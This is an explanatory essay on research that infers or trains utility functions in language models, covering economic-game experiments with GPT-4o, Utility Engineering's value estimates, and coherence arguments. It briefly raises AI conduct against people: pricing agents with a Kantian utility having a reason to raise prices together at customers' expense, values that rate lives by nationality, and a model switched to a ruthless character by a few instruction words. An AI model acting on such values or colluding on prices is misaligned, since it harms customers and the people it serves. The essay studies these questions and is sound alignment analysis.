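In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2024, on worked examples instead of rewards. Before training, they had it play three kinds of game and compared its choices with those of 112 people in van Leeuwen and Alger's study. GPT-4o cooperated far more than the people did. Instructions to be selfish or to follow a Kantian principle changed its average choices, but it still cooperated a great deal under both.

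Lu and colleagues trained a selfish version of GPT-4o on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. For each game, they worked out what a player should do to maximise his own expected payoff, wrote out the reasoning and the answer, and trained the model to reproduce them. They trained a second version in the same way on the utility function of *homo moralis*, with k set to 1/2. In most of the examples, they chose payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would have led to a different answer.

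They then tested both versions on new prisoner's dilemmas and on two games not used in training. In the trust game, one player can invest money, which increases the total, and the other decides whether to return some of the money. In their ultimatum game, a proposer chooses between an equal split and one that favours himself.

| | People | GPT-4o before training | Selfish version | Kantian version |
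|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training clearly worked for second movers in the prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish version never reciprocated cooperation. But in the trust game it returned money more than half the time, although it would have earned more by keeping everything. In the ultimatum game it always rejected an offer of 15 points, even though rejecting left it with only 10.

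The selfish version also always cooperated when it moved first. In one game, it did so even though its own stated expectations implied that cooperating would earn about 27 points on average and defecting would earn 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperating first was the correct answer in too many of the training examples.

The best evidence that the Kantian version weighed payoffs comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In five of the six games, it always repaid cooperation. In the sixth, with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it did so only 32 percent of the time. This was the only game in which an exploiter and his victim together earned more than two cooperators, 100 points against 90. If everyone cooperated when moving first and exploited when moving second, players would average 50 points instead of 45, so repaying cooperation is no longer the best rule for everyone to follow. A model with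 a fixed rule of repaying cooperation would have done so in this game too.

But the Kantian version did not always follow its formula. When mutual cooperation paid 55 and mutual defection paid 20, the formula and the model's own expectations together favoured exploiting a cooperator, by about 58 to 53, but the model repaid cooperation every time. Lu and colleagues point out that a Kantian player would accept any offer in their ultimatum game, but their Kantian version rejected about half of the unequal ones.

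The largest departure came when Lu and colleagues had pairs of models set prices for two competing firms. If each firm chooses its most profitable price given the other's, both charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. Untrained GPT-4o models charged more than 1.47, whether the instructions emphasised long-run profit or competition. When the instructions emphasised competition, the Kantian versions often charged slightly less than 1.47.

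Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that moral preferences can make pricing more competitive, but the formula implies the opposite. A firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more, and with k at 1/2 both firms would charge about 1.71. The formula leaves out customers because it includes only the players' payoffs. The low prices may have been good for customers, but the utility function the researchers tried to install does not explain them. The researchers also ran each pairing only three times.

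Another test concerned self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians. The selfish version rated its willingness to buy such a car at 87.5 out of 100 when the scenario had it travelling with a co-worker, but at 20 when the companion was a family member. It rated its willingness to buy a car that protected the family member at 0, so the drop does not look like self-interest. The Kantian version's ratings hardly changed with the companion, at 67 and 66, but the untrained model's ratings were already similar, at 71 and 66.

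*MoralReason* (2025) criticises both attempts for staying close to game theory, where success is weak evidence of moral reasoning in general. It also objects that they focus on the model's final answer and ignore the reasoning behind it. This second objection applies more to Tennant and colleagues than to Lu and colleagues, who used examples that included each step of the calculation.

These results also depend on the model. When Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason through problems, the models almost never cooperated. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may not share its generosity. The title of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) suggests that models still differ in when they cooperate.

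### Working out a model's utilities from its answers

Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the untrained GPT-4o's choices. They estimated a weight of 0.61 on being ahead of the other player, compared with 0.24 for people, and a Kantian weight of 0.05. They don't claim that these weights describe GPT-4o's real motives. Since it cooperated at almost the same rate whatever the payoffs, they suggest that it may have been following a rule such as "cooperate when possible".

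Their six prisoner's dilemmas can't distinguish a weight of 0.61 from the rule, because both predict that GPT-4o would repay cooperation in every game. In the most tempting game, exploiting a cooperator earned 45 points more than cooperating and put the exploiter 80 points ahead, so a player with a weight above 0.56 would cooperate. If the researchers had lowered that game's payoff for mutual cooperation from 45 to 25, the threshold would have risen to 0.81. A model with a weight of 0.61 would then exploit its partner, while one following the rule would still cooperate.

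Mazeika, Yin and colleagues inferred utilities on a much larger scale in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two events they preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

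A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers gave each event a range of utilities instead of a single number. The range is a bell curve with an average, μ, and a variance, σ². The probability that the model prefers event x to event y is then

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's answers and used them to predict others.

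The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring the parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a car, and the car to the parrot. Three answers chosen by tossing a coin would form a circle a quarter of the time, but fewer than 1 percent of the largest models' sets of three answers did. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models had developed value systems of their own.

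Some of the inferred values were disturbing. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country in which every additional life adds less utility. They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the method can exaggerate such differences, because if a model's utility barely rises between one life and ten, even a slight preference for one country will produce a large exchange rate.

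### Shah's objection

Some writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will probably act as if they maximised a utility function, because a system with inconsistent preferences would make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replied that this doesn't show such systems will pursue goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that ranks its exact sequence of twitches above every other.

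Shah's argument counts against inferring that a model has goals directly from the consistency of its answers. A model could rank 500 events consistently because it had learned which ones people usually describe as good, without being disposed to bring any of them about. The results of Mazeika and colleagues are still not trivial, because the researchers kept each event's utility fixed across comparisons. A model's answers could therefore have contradicted one another, as the smaller models' answers often did.

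*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that Shah's argument is sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. It proposes asking when it is useful to treat something as maximising utility. This is useful for a chess program, because a utility function as short as "prefers winning" can predict many of its moves. It isn't useful for the twitching creature, whose utility function would be as long as the list of its twitches and couldn't predict the next one.

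An inferred utility is therefore more informative if it predicts choices of a different kind from those used to calculate it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest inferred utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is better evidence than another choice between A and B, though the models were still only describing what they would do.

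The utilities should also stay the same when a researcher rewords the question. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which keeps a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a preference but makes it look like indifference. Lu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues, who estimated how much models dislike inequality from the way they divided money. The models' choices had a clear structure in simple tasks, but they changed with the wording and became less stable in more complicated tasks. We can infer little about what a model will do elsewhere from an estimate that changes with the wording.

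Researchers can also look inside a model, which is much harder to do with a person. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate an event's utility from a model's internal activity while the model processed a description of the event. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to the models' answers. The internal activity therefore contains information about utility, but the model may not use it to choose. Researchers could test this by changing the relevant activity and checking whether the model's choices change. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the same method to questions about schooling, notes that researchers have already changed other model behaviours by intervening in this way.

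### Whether to give AI systems preferences at all

Even an accurate utility function may be the wrong way to specify how an AI system should behave. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues draw on philosophical criticism of preference theory much like Sen's. They argue that preferences leave out the reasons behind people's values, that some values can't be compared on a single scale, and that a consistent set of preferences can still be unacceptable. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

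The pricing experiment shows why this proposal is attractive. Two pricing programs with the Kantian utility function would have a reason to raise prices together, because the function leaves out customers. A standard for pricing agents could instead forbid them to coordinate with competitors. That standard would be based on what we expect of firms in a market, and a ranking of the two firms' profits doesn't include those expectations.

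A defender of utility functions can reply that the designer chose a bad one and should have included the customers' losses. Standards also conflict. An agent that must be honest with a seller and keep its client's secrets needs some way to choose when it can't do both, and a designer who writes a utility function has to decide in advance how much each matters. Tennant and colleagues had to turn even their rule against exploiting cooperators into a penalty of 3 before they could train a model on it.

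Precise formulas also make failures easier to find. The formula implies a price of 1.71, and without that figure we couldn't say that the Kantian version's prices departed from its utility function. If Lu and colleagues had trained it to "price responsibly", the low prices would have looked like a success. This is a good reason to test systems with utility functions, but it doesn't show that a single sum can represent everything a system should respect. A designer could agree on a standard first, then use a utility function to train the system and check whether it follows the standard.

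### Telling concern from rules and imitation

Suppose a model cooperates in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game after being told that its partner has cooperated. It might be giving its partner's payoff a weight of 0.7, following a rule never to defect against a cooperator, or copying how people behave in similar stories. A researcher can tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of the game at a time.

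| Change to the game | Weight of 0.7 on partner's payoff | Rule against defecting on a cooperator | Imitation of familiar stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperates | Cooperates | Probably cooperates |
| Defecting pays 50 instead of 5 | Defects | Cooperates | Probably cooperates if the story is familiar |
| Partner gets 3 whatever the model does | Defects | Cooperates | Probably cooperates if the story is familiar |
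| Same payoffs, unfamiliar story and labels | Cooperates | Cooperates | May change |

The researcher would also need to vary which option comes first, since a habit of choosing action1 can look like any of the three. The model should also play games unlike those it was trained on. The Kantian version of GPT-4o responded to payoffs in new prisoner's dilemmas, but its choices in the ultimatum game and the prices it set did not fit the same formula.

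Good imitation is harder to rule out. A model trained on enough text about considerate people might work out what such a person would do in any of these games. It would then respond to every change exactly as a model that puts a weight of 0.7 on its partner's payoff does. We could predict its choices in games without knowing which kind of model it was. The difference would matter if the model could also imitate someone ruthless, because a few words in its instructions might then switch it from one character to the other. A researcher could test for this by writing the model's instructions in a ruthless person's voice, without telling it to be selfish, and checking whether its weight on the partner's payoff stays near 0.7.
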